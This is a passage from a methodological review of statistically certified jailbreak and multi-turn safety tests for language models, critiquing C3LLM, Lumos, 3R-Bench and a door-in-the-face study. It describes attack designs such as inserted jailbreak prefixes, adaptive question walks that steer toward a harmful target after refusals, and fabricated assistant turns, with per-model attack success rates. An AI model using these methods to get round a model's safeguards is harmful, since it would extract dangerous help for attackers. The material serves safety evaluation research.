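On the DecodingTrust sets, the rate depends on the number of groups compared, because the judge reports bias whenever the model agrees with a stereotype about one group and disagrees about another. When Chaudhary and colleagues added a third racial group, Mistral's bounds under soft prefixes fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. A model that agreed at random half the time would give matching answers about two groups in half of trials, but about three groups in only a quarter, so some of the fall would occur even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

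### The same construction as a program

In Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues write the mixture as a program that samples from a small graph. Each helper instruction has a selector node with two neighbours, one holding the helper's text and the other blank. The program chooses the helper with weight ρ and the blank with weight 1 − ρ. Another node links the selectors, and the program uses it to draw the order in which it visits them. Joining the chosen texts gives the contents of one gap. The complete program then runs as follows:

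1. Declare an error probability of 0.05, 1,000 samples and the Clopper-Pearson method.
2. Begin the prefix with the first instruction of the main jailbreak.
3. For each remaining instruction, draw fresh contents for the gap and append them, followed by the instruction.
4. Put the finished prefix before both prompts of a pair and send each to the model separately.
5. Give both responses to the judge and record a single verdict.

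Lumos repeats the last four steps for every sample, starting from the same state each time. The program omits mutation. Its main advantage is that every probability is explicit, so another tester can change one without rewriting the rest. One more selector node, choosing between the finished prefix and a blank, would add an insertion probability.

Chaudhary and colleagues also used the program to test whether sampled prefixes lead models to reveal private email addresses. They sampled 50 prefixes for each of ten prompts based on emails from the energy company Enron, and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a safe response to each prefixed prompt. For each of the ten prompts, they averaged these bounds over the prefixes, with a margin for sampling error. They also certified the same prompts without prefixes. The table shows the bounds on the probability of a safe response, averaged over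 the ten prompts.

| Model | With sampled prefixes | Without prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39–90% | 18–100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52–76% | 55–76% |

One of the paper's headline results is that Qwen3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address under adversarial prompts. The right-hand column shows the same 24% without prefixes, so the figure isn't evidence that the prefixes had any effect. It comes entirely from three of the ten prompts, for which the upper bound for safety was 21% both with and without prefixes. For the other seven, the upper bound was 100%.

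The evidence for Llama is more suggestive. With prefixes, the upper bound on safety fell below 100% for four prompts, and was as low as 56% for one of them, which shows that the model leaks addresses under this distribution. But the prefixes may not have increased the leakage, because the interval for that prompt without prefixes was 23% to 100%. These bounds cover all the responses a model could give. When Chaudhary and colleagues instead took one response per prompt from each model's default decoder, the interval for the probability of a safe response was 94% to 99% for both models.

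### The insertion formula

The bias test puts a prefix before every prompt. C3LLM does so only some of the time. For a query *v* and an insertion probability *p*, Wang and colleagues define the distribution of the text *a* that the model receives as

$$D_{\text{jb}}(a\mid v)=(1-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=v\}+p\sum_{g}D_{\text{prefix}}(g)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\,\|\,v\}.$$

Here *g* ‖ *v* is the prefix followed by the query, and the symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The tester sends the query unchanged with probability 1 − *p*, and with probability *p* draws a prefix and puts it before the query. In C3LLM, the tester makes this choice separately for every query in a conversation.

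### One turn: the mixture rate

For a test with a single turn, the harmful-response rate is the familiar weighted average of the bare and jailbroken rates, with *p* in place of λ:

$$R(p)=(1-p)\,r_0+p\,r_1.$$

Here *r*₀ is the bare rate, and *r*₁ is the jailbroken rate averaged over queries and prefixes. *R*(*p*) is a straight line from *r*₀ to *r*₁, with slope *r*₁ − *r*₀.

Two such lines can cross, and then the choice of *p* determines which model looks safer. For example, model A might give harmful responses to 1% of bare requests and 60% of jailbroken ones, while model B does so for 5% and 20%.

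| Insertion probability | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% | A |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 5.8% | A |
| 0.091 | 6.4% | 6.4% | equal |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 8.0% | B |
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.0% | B |

Setting the two rates equal gives the crossing point:

$$p^{*}=\frac{r_0^B-r_0^A}{(r_0^B-r_0^A)+(r_1^A-r_1^B)}=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.40}\approx 0.091.$$

Model A has the lower attack success rate when the insertion probability is below about 9%, and model B has the lower rate above that. Each ranking is correct for its own test distribution, so model A is safer for users who almost never attempt a jailbreak, and model B is safer where at least a tenth of requests contain one. The crossing point is this low because A's advantage on bare requests is only 4 percentage points, while B's advantage on jailbroken requests is 40.

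The two component rates also can't be recovered from a single mixture rate. A rate of 12.8% at *p* = 0.2 could come from model A, from a model that fails on 12.8% of both bare and jailbroken requests, or from one that fails on 16% of bare requests and never under jailbreak. If the tester publishes *r*₀ and *r*₁ separately, anyone can calculate the one-turn rate for whatever *p* they think realistic.

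Separate measurement also makes it easier to tell the models apart. With 50 samples at *p* = 0.2, A would typically give six harmful responses and B four, and the 95% intervals, 4.5% to 24.3% and 2.2% to 19.2%, largely overlap. With 50 samples at *p* = 1, A would typically give 30 and B ten, and the intervals, 45% to 74% and 10% to 34%, do not overlap. At *p* = 0.2, only about ten of the 50 samples carry a prefix, and the other 40 provide no information about the difference in jailbroken rates.

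### Several turns: exposure accumulates

C3LLM uses an insertion probability of 0.2 by default, in conversations of five turns. The chance that at least one of the five queries carries a prefix is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5\approx 0.67.$$

When each of five turns has an independent 20% chance of getting a prefix, 67% of conversations contain at least one prefix and 26% contain two or more. A prefix also stays in the context for every later turn. The chance that the context contains a prefix is therefore 20% at the first turn, 36% at the second, 49% at the third, 59% at the fourth and 67% at the fifth. On average, 46% of responses have a prefix in their context, more than twice the nominal 20%.

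C3LLM counts a conversation as a failure if the judge flags any of its responses. The failure rate then depends on how many prefixes the conversation received and where they fell. Let *g_k* be the failure probability of a conversation with exactly *k* prefixes, averaged over their possible positions. For *n* turns,

$$R(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,g_k.$$

This is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, and for one turn it reduces to the straight line. Its slope at any *p* is a weighted sum of the steps from each *g_k* to the next:

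$$R'(p)=n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-1-k}\,(g_{k+1}-g_k).$$

If each further prefix raises the failure probability, every step is positive and the rate rises throughout. If further prefixes lower it beyond some number, the rate can rise and then fall. Take a conversation of two turns that fails 10% of the time with no prefix, 50% with one and 30% with two, perhaps because the repetition makes the attack easier to recognise. The formula becomes

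$$R(p)=0.1+0.8p-0.6p^2.$$

The rate rises from 10% at *p* = 0 to a peak of about 37% at *p* = 0.67, then falls to 30% at *p* = 1. A tester who measured only the two endpoints and drew a straight line between them would estimate 23% at *p* = 0.67.

Such a peak requires some interaction between turns, unless the prefixes are counterproductive even singly. Suppose instead that the model treated every turn as a fresh request, with the one-turn rate *R*₁(*p*) each time. The five-turn rate would be

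$$1-(1-R_1(p))^5,$$

which always rises with *p* when the jailbroken rate exceeds the bare rate. For the example models at *p* = 0.2 it would be 50% for A and 34% for B, and their ranking would still flip at 9%. Real conversations don't satisfy this assumption, since earlier prefixes and responses stay in view.

A tester therefore needs six quantities, *g*₀ to *g*₅, to know the whole curve for five turns. Recording the number of prefixes in each sampled conversation would help estimate them. But at *p* = 0.2, fewer than one conversation in a hundred contains four or five prefixes, so a test at that setting provides almost no information about how the model behaves when nearly every query carries a jailbreak.

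### What happened when C3LLM varied the probability

Wang and colleagues measured part of this curve by repeating their certification on five models at insertion probabilities from 0 to 1. The conversations consisted of randomly ordered questions about a harmful target, each milder than a direct request for it.

For DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, the bounds on the failure rate generally rose with the insertion probability *p*. For Llama 3.3 70B, they rose as *p* increased from zero to moderate values, then fell slightly as *p* approached 1. The highest bounds for these three models typically occurred when *p* was between about 0.6 and 1. The bounds for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b stayed low and roughly flat.

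Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama can partly resist jailbreaks when they become very frequent and conspicuous. The polynomial allows for this, but their data do not establish it. With their default of 50 conversations per certificate, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a slight decline could easily be chance. Comparing conversations with exactly two prefixes and exactly five, drawn from the same questions, would test the explanation directly.

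The more serious limitation is that the experiment used only one randomly selected scenario (one harmful target with its set of related questions) and drew every prefix from one main jailbreak and its helpers. A flat curve therefore shows only that these prefixes made little difference to the model on that scenario. The result doesn't extend to other jailbreaks, because changing the prefix distribution would replace every *g_k* except *g*₀. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 failed more often on cybercrime when the questions followed related topics, with no prefixes, than when they came in random order with prefixes at *p* = 0.2. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of order or prefixes because both differ, but it shows that a model that resists this family of prefixes can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

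The insertion rule can also depend on the model's behaviour. In another single-scenario experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted a mutated prefix whenever the model had refused the previous query. Refusals already influenced the choice of the next question in these conversations. The 95% interval for the failure rate was 21% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 4, 15% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b and 76% to 95% for Mistral-Large. A model that refuses more often receives more prefixes under this rule, so the models no longer face the same mixture of inputs. Wang and colleagues report no matching run without prefixes on that scenario, so it is unclear how much of each rate the prefixes caused.

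## Choosing the sequence of questions in a conversation

A test distribution for conversations must cover the choice and order of questions as well as the prefixes. A certified bound requires a probability for every possible sequence of questions. C3LLM (Wang et al.) obtains these probabilities from a graph of related questions and four random rules for choosing questions from it.

### A graph of related questions

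The 68 main scenarios come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 28 on chemical and biological harm and 40 on cybercrime. Each scenario has a harmful target *q\**, the information the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to ask for the target directly, so they had language models write milder, related questions. Each scenario has 100 questions in 20 groups of five, and each group centres on a person or book connected with the target.

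A sentence-embedding model turns each query *u* into a vector *e_u* that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two queries is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{e_u\cdot e_v}{\lVert e_u\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the queries have little in common. Two queries are neighbours in the graph if their similarity lies between 0.4 and 0.8, a range that excludes unrelated pairs and near-duplicates.

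A conversation uses five of the 100 queries without repeats, so there are about nine billion possible sequences. To avoid repeats, the random process keeps track of the current query *v* and the set *S* of queries already chosen. A process that moves only between neighbours may reach a query with no unused neighbours before it has chosen five queries. C3LLM excludes these incomplete sequences and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

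### Four rules for the next query

The simplest distribution ignores the graph. The first query is equally likely to be any of the 100, and each later query *w* is equally likely to be any that remains:

$$\Pr(w\mid v,S)=\frac{1}{100-|S|},\qquad w\notin S.$$

Wang and colleagues add jailbreak prefixes only to this distribution, with an insertion probability of 0.2 for each query.

A graph path keeps consecutive queries related. C3LLM builds it backwards, drawing the final query uniformly from all 100 and then repeatedly choosing a predecessor from the unused neighbours. With *N(v)* for the neighbours of *v*, the rule is

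$$\Pr(w\mid v,S)=\frac{1}{|N(v)\setminus S|},\qquad w\in N(v)\setminus S.$$

The tester then asks the queries in reverse order, ending with the first one drawn. Some paths are more likely than others, because each unused neighbour of a query has a one in two chance of being drawn next if there are two, but a one in 40 chance if there are 40.

The target-ended path uses the same backward rule but restricts the final query to those that resemble the harmful target without nearly duplicating it:

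$$Q_T=\{v:0.4<\mathrm{sim}(v,q^*)<0.8\},\qquad \Pr(v_{\text{last}}=v)=\frac{1}{|Q_T|}\ \text{ for } v\in Q_T.$$

The adaptive walk runs forwards and responds to the model. It starts at a random query and divides the unused neighbours into those at least as similar to the target as the current query and those less similar. If the model answered the current query, the closer neighbours form the favoured set *H* and the others form *L*. If the model refused, the two sets swap. Each favoured query has 2.5 times the weight of each unfavoured one:

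$$\Pr(w\mid v,S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{2.5}{2.5|H|+|L|}, & w\in H,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2.5|H|+|L|}, & w\in L.\end{cases}$$

Suppose six unused neighbours are closer to the target and nine are farther away. The walk moves closer with probability 15/24 (62.5%) after an answer, and moves away with probability 22.5/28.5 (about 79%) after a refusal.

### The certified rates

Wang and colleagues call one scenario combined with one distribution a specification. They sampled 50 conversations per model for each specification, and GPT-4o judged whether any response in each conversation revealed the harmful target. They computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation contains such a response. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the scenarios in each set for five of the six models.

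| Set and model | Random with prefixes | Path | Target-ended path | Adaptive walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybercrime** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
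| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| **Chemical and biological** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 22.1–49.8% | 22.9–50.8% | 21.2–48.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 55.4–82.1% | 31.8–60.7% | 43.2–71.8% | 45.2–73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 11.6–35.9% | 19.5–45.7% | 14.6–40.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 7.2–29.1% | 4.5–24.3% | 10.1–33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |

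The sixth model was Amazon's Nova Premier. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, describe its risk as consistently low, largely because its built-in guardrails often blocked potentially unsafe content.

The most damaging distribution depends on the model and the subject. In cybercrime, random queries with prefixes gave DeepSeek-R1 its highest bounds but Claude Sonnet 4 its lowest. Claude's median interval rose from 2.8–20.5% with prefixes to 19.5–46.7% under the adaptive walk. Llama's bounds in cybercrime were slightly higher on target-ended paths than with prefixes, but in a smaller test on illegal activities, its median interval was 30.9–59.7% with prefixes and 13.1–38.2% on target-ended paths.

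Models that look equally risky under one distribution can differ in measured risk under another. In the chemical and biological set, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large have the same median interval with prefixes, which corresponds to 35 harmful conversations in 50. Under the adaptive walk, the median interval corresponds to 30 in 50 for Mistral-Large and 17 in 50 for DeepSeek-R1.

### What the medians cover

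Every specification has 50 conversations, so both interval limits rise with the number of harmful ones, and the medians of the lower and upper limits describe the scenario in the middle of the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's 72.1–93.5% in cybercrime is the average of the intervals for 42 and 43 harmful conversations in 50, the two middle counts among 40 scenarios. Like the averaged bias bounds, this range is not itself a certificate. It doesn't give 95% confidence that DeepSeek-R1's average risk in cybercrime is above 72.1%, because the median does not depend on how far above or below it the other scenarios fall.

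By contrast, the average risk over 40 scenarios, with 2,000 conversations spread evenly across them, has a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points. That error would not apply to other cybercrime requests, for which the sample is only 40 scenarios. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of eight models in three-turn conversations about self-treatment, addresses this by resampling whole scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all turns and all eight models' conversations on a scenario together. Its intervals therefore reflect variation between scenarios, and each resample compares the models on the same set.

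The 95% confidence level also applies to each of the 1,632 intervals (68 scenarios, four distributions and six models) separately, not to all of them together. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing its true rate, so as many as 82 misses would be unsurprising, and a tester couldn't tell which intervals had missed. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, a tester could divide the 5% error probability equally among them. A specification with no harmful conversations in 50 would then have an upper limit of 19.9% instead of 7.1%.

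Wang and colleagues chose 50 samples because the intervals appeared to stabilise at about that number in a test on one scenario. But the intervals keep narrowing with more samples. At a measured rate of 50%, the interval is 29 percentage points wide with 50 samples and 14 points with 200. Many of the differences in the table are too small to establish with 50 conversations in a single scenario, although a consistent difference across 40 scenarios would be much stronger evidence.

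They also write that an interval of 40% to 60% implies that at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger a harmful response. This follows only if all sequences are equally likely, which is not the case for paths. For a path distribution, a lower bound of 40% refers to 40% of the probability, which may come from a much smaller share of the sequences.

### What the differences between distributions show

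Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that jailbreak prefixes are largely ineffective against the safer models, while the weaker models remain vulnerable to them. The main experiment cannot show this, because it has no condition that uses random queries without prefixes. Claude's higher rate on cybercrime paths could come from the related questions, or the prefixes could have made it more cautious, or both. The test of insertion probabilities included a run without prefixes, but on only one scenario.

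The two path distributions allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how C3LLM draws the final query. In cybercrime, ending near the target raised the median bounds for all five models in the table. In the chemical and biological set, it raised them for Mistral and Llama, hardly changed DeepSeek's and left Claude's the same. For gpt-oss-120b, the median fell from eight to six harmful conversations in 50. Wang and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but it was consistent only in cybercrime.

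They also conclude that shaping the last question is effective for attackers. But C3LLM builds the path backwards from that question, so moving it closer to the target tends to bring the other four closer too. To measure the effect of the last question alone, a tester would have to change it while keeping the first four fixed.

They attribute the adaptive walk's effect to its use of refusals, which made up roughly 20% of responses from gpt-oss-120b and 15% from Claude in their samples. The target-ended path does not use refusals, yet in cybercrime it gave Claude the same median interval as the adaptive walk and gpt-oss-120b nearly the same. A five-query conversation has four moves, and at a 15% refusal rate an average of only 0.6 of them follow a refusal. Most of the effect could therefore come from the walk's drift towards the target after each answer. Running the same walk without the refusal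 signal would show how much the refusals add.

The adaptive walk also sends different questions to different models, because a model's refusals affect which questions it gets next. The Clopper-Pearson interval remains valid, since conversations with one model are still independent draws from one process. Comparing the rates between models shows how each fares against an attacker who follows this rule, but not whether one model responds more safely than another to the same questions.

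The difference between DeepSeek and Mistral in the chemical and biological set holds despite this objection, because it also appears on target-ended paths, where the questions do not depend on the model. The median on those paths was 18 harmful conversations in 50 for DeepSeek and 29 in 50 for Mistral.

### The comparison with single queries

Wang and colleagues compared their certificates with two simpler tests on the same queries. In the first, they sent each of a scenario's 100 queries to the model separately and recorded the fraction of harmful responses. In the second, they kept the original groups of five, asked each group in order as a conversation, and recorded the fraction of the 20 conversations that led to a harmful response. The table shows how many specifications had a certified lower limit more than five percentage points above the simpler test's rate.

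| Model | Chemical and biological, of 112: single queries | Chemical and biological, of 112: fixed conversations | Cybercrime, of 160: single queries | Cybercrime, of 160: fixed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 29 | 157 | 22 |
| Mistral-Large | 100 | 30 | 151 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 14 | 143 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51 | 1 | 110 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 1 | 95 | 16 |

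These counts also show some variation that the medians don't. Claude's median in the chemical and biological set was one harmful conversation in 50 under every distribution. But for 11 of its 112 specifications, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-query rate, and therefore above 5%. A lower limit above 5% requires at least seven harmful conversations in 50.

Across all five models, the certified lower limit exceeded the single-query rate by the required margin in 982 of 1,360 specifications, or 72%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are not directly comparable, but take this to indicate that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, because a conversation has five chances to produce a harmful response and a single query has one. If each turn had an independent 10% chance of producing a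 harmful response, 41% of conversations would contain at least one.

In a test of 50 such conversations, 20 or 21 would typically be harmful. With 20, the lower limit is 26%, well above the 15% needed to enter the table, even though the model would behave exactly as it does with single queries. Even a single-query rate of 5% would typically be enough.

Turns in a real conversation are not independent, but *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, includes two inequalities that do not assume independence. The probability of at least one harmful response is at most the sum of the probabilities at each turn, which is 50% for five turns at 10% each. If the risk at each turn is at least 10% whenever all earlier turns were safe, the probability over five turns is at least 41%. Without that condition, it could be as low as 10%, for example if the same tenth of conversations failed at every turn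 and the rest never did.

Wang and colleagues could have corrected for the scoring with data they already had. Let *s(v)* be the probability of a harmful response when query *v* is sent alone. If the model treated every query as a fresh request, a conversation with queries *v*₀ to *v*₄ would be harmful with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{4}\bigl(1-s(v_i)\bigr).$$

Averaging this over the sampled sequences would give a single-query baseline with the same any-of-five standard. The two path distributions add no prefixes, so if their rate exceeded this baseline, that would be evidence that the conversation history itself increased the risk.

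Even this baseline would be ambiguous, because some queries refer back to earlier turns, and a model that receives such a query alone may not know what it is about. Wang and colleagues found examples in which earlier turns made the harmful target clearer, and others in which unrelated questions seemed to make a refusal less likely. Both effects can raise the harmful-response rate, but only the second is a failure to refuse a request that the model already understood.

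### The comparison with fixed conversations

The fixed conversations are a closer comparison because they also have five turns. Compared with them, the certified lower limit was higher by the required margin in only 170 of 1,360 specifications (12.5%). Most of the advantage over single queries therefore disappears when both tests allow five opportunities for harm.

Some of the remaining cases are probably due to chance, because each fixed rate comes from only 20 conversations. If both kinds of conversation had a true rate of 50% and all draws were independent, the lower limit from 50 conversations would still exceed the rate measured on the other 20 by more than five points about 7% of the time. The four distributions for a scenario also share one baseline, so a baseline that is low by chance can add several specifications to the count.

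The table includes specifications whose certified lower limit is well above the fixed rate, but there is no corresponding count of those whose certified upper limit is well below it. The results show that fixed conversations can understate the risk under another distribution in some scenarios, but not how often they overstate it.

### Longer conversations

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of length by varying the number of queries on target-ended paths for one randomly selected scenario. Longer conversations generally had higher bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. The bounds for gpt-oss-120b changed only slightly. Those for Mistral also changed little, because they were already high for short conversations.

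The scoring would produce a higher attack success rate in longer conversations even if history had no effect. With an independent 10% risk per turn, the rate would be 27% after three turns and 65% after ten. Liu and colleagues apply the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate how long a conversation can remain acceptably safe. Under their persistence assumption, a 98% probability of staying safe at each turn guarantees at least a 90% probability of staying safe for five turns, because the combined risk over five turns is at most five times 2%, or 10%.

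To find out whether a model becomes less safe as a conversation continues, the tester has to report results for each turn separately. *TAF-MED* does this for its three turns. It also reports the share of conversations with any unsafe response and, among those that began with a safe response, the share that later turned unsafe. This last figure excludes first-turn failures, but the model still has two later chances to fail. Comparisons between attacks have a similar problem, because some attacks get more chances to succeed than others. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks and found that controlling turns, retries, sampled strategies and judges substantially changed their ranking.

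Most of the other settings that Wang and colleagues varied made little difference. Varying the number of queries from 50 to 150 changed the bounds only modestly, as did varying the adaptive walk's weight ratio from 1.5 to 3.5. Changing the similarity thresholds had no significant effect on Llama's bounds. This suggests that the results don't depend on the exact thresholds, but it is also weak evidence against the idea that closely related questions make a path dangerous. All these tests used one scenario, so they don't show that the settings are unimportant in others.

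### Whole conversations and separate steps

C3LLM samples whole conversations, so its intervals don't depend on an assumption about how earlier turns affect the risk at a later one. A tester who examines steps separately and combines the results has to make such an assumption. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* for AI agents that must pass several milestones in order. They ask what a test with no successes proves about a longer campaign of attempts.

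Their bound requires that, after every possible history, the agent's chance of success in use is no higher than it was in the test. The test cannot check this condition, and a limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose a hidden feature makes every step succeed in 10% of campaigns and every step fail in the others. Each step tested from a fresh start then succeeds 10% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 1%, but the true probability of completing both is 10%.

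The bound also depends on how much progress an agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can certify with 97.5% confidence that its probability of finishing is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they can certify this for only ten attempts. In C3LLM, a refusal does not erase the conversation, so the attacker can still use whatever the model revealed earlier.

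### Certificates for newer models

The published bounds describe models from 2024 and 2025. Amazon's technical report on the Nova 2 models (2025) lists the framework among its safety evaluations under another name, QRLLM. The report describes the models' performance as strong but gives no bounds from this test, so readers cannot compare Nova 2 with the six earlier models.

Related work has not filled the gap. Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote C3LLM's path distribution as a Lumos program, but their new certificates cover driving images and the privacy of email addresses. Liu and colleagues certified conversations with other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these models are no newer.

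For models that rarely fail, testing 50 conversations per specification will mostly find no failures, which leaves an upper confidence limit of 7.1% on the failure rate. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to find rare harmful responses with fewer samples, and suggest extending it from single queries to conversations. They note that this requires a model of how the user replies to each response. C3LLM's transition rules could serve as a simple user model, at least for open models whose activations the tester can alter.

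## How earlier text changes the answer to the same request

C3LLM's sampled conversations differ in both their questions and their histories, so the rates cannot be used to measure how much the earlier turns contributed. A controlled experiment keeps the final request word for word and changes only the text before it, which makes each request its own control.

Let *Y_i(h)* be 1 if the model complies with request *i* after history *h*, and 0 if it does not. With ∅ for no history, the average effect of *h* over *n* requests is

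$$\Delta(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(h)-Y_i(\varnothing)\bigr]=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Here *b* counts the requests that the model answers only after the history, and *c* counts those it answers only when asked directly. The same difference can come from very different numbers of switched requests, since *b* = 30 and *c* = 25 give the same result as *b* = 5 and *c* = 0. Because decoders often sample at random, a few requests will switch even if the history has no effect, but those switches should be about equally common in both directions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether the split between *b* and *c* is more uneven than expected by chance.

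### Fabricated refusals and acceptances

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong et al., 2026) applied this design to cybersecurity. Its benchmark, 3R-Bench, contains 150 real questions from the Security StackExchange forum, divided equally into benign, ambiguous and high-risk requests. The ambiguous requests involve techniques that both defenders and attackers use, or leave it unclear whether the user has permission. Complying with them is not necessarily wrong, so the compliance rates below are not attack success rates.

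In the main experiment, the final request follows two earlier exchanges about the same request, in which the assistant appears to refuse or accept. The researchers, not the model under test, wrote these replies. A response counts as compliance only if it provides the requested capability without holding back anything important. Partial help, refusals and blocks by the provider's filter all count as non-compliance.

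Each of the eight models was tested on the 50 ambiguous requests, giving 400 model-request pairs. The models complied in 75.3% of pairs when they received the request directly, 57.8% after a fabricated refusal and 81.0% after a fabricated acceptance. In 106 pairs, the model complied after the fabricated acceptance but not after the fabricated refusal. The reverse happened in 13 pairs, so the difference between the two compliance rates is 23.25 percentage points. The table shows the compliance rates for each model.

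| Model | Direct | After fabricated refusal | After fabricated acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 74% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 48% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 40% | 72% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 50% | 88% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 92% | 100% |

The fabricated refusal lowered compliance for every model. The fabricated acceptance raised MiniMax's compliance rate by 22 points but lowered Sonnet's by 24.

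The average rise after acceptance is also less certain than the fall after refusal. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 10.25 points for the rise and 12.0 to 23.0 for the fall. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 20 requests, five models and three responses per condition, compliance was 93.0% for direct requests, 74.3% after refusal and 90.0% after acceptance. The high direct rate left little room for a rise. In another panel, with ten requests and all eight models, compliance was 6 to 10 points higher after acceptance than for direct requests in each of three rounds.

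Another control tested whether the accepted request has to be the same one. On 20 ambiguous requests, compliance was 41.9% after a refusal, 67.5% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated request, and 76.9% after it had accepted the same one. Most of the gap between refusal and acceptance therefore doesn't depend on repeating the request. It is unclear whether the unrelated acceptance made models more willing or just lacked the discouraging effect of a refusal. The comparison doesn't include a direct rate for the same 20 requests, which would help separate these explanations.

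### A dialogue that leads up to the task

Compliance in 3R-Bench fell from 74.2% to 57.2% when a conversation divided the task into stages, even though gradual approaches are a common form of multi-turn jailbreak. Yang and colleagues placed each of 75 requests, 25 from each risk group, in a fixed dialogue that discussed the task in stages and then asked for another version of the result. Because the final message differs from the original request, this experiment compares two ways of presenting a task and does not isolate the effect of earlier conversation on an identical request.

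The fall came mainly from three models. The number of compliant responses, out of 75 each, fell from 72 to 37 for Opus, from 67 to 20 for Sonnet and from 46 to 15 for MiniMax. It rose from 44 to 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 39 to 46 for Terra. The provider's filter had blocked 19 of the direct requests to Sol and ten of those to Terra, but it blocked none of the dialogues. Each increase is smaller than the number of direct requests blocked for that model, so the filter, rather than the models, may account for both increases.

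The staged dialogue may have helped some models identify the overall task. Yang and colleagues searched the responses for references to the earlier conversation and found them in 57 of the 105 that changed from compliance to refusal, compared with 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. But compliance with benign requests also fell, from 199 to 180 of 200, so harmful intent can't be the only reason compliance fell.

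### Asking for something larger first

Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique studied in social psychology, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller one. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the technique on nine models.

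Each of the 60 items is a request for an opinion on which member of a class of real institutions is the worst in some respect. The larger request is for a ranking of the whole class, a declaration that the ranking is objectively correct, and an insult to anyone who disagrees. The model replies to the larger request, and that reply stays in the history when the smaller request follows. Jordan ran every item ten times in each condition and counted a response as compliant only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was. Opus 5 had refused each item at least once in a preliminary screen, but Jordan measured the direct rate afresh.

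The table shows compliance with the smaller request in four conditions. The last column comes from a separate run, in which the direct rates were within 2.1 points of those shown.

| Model | Direct | After a benign question | After the larger request | After an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
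| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

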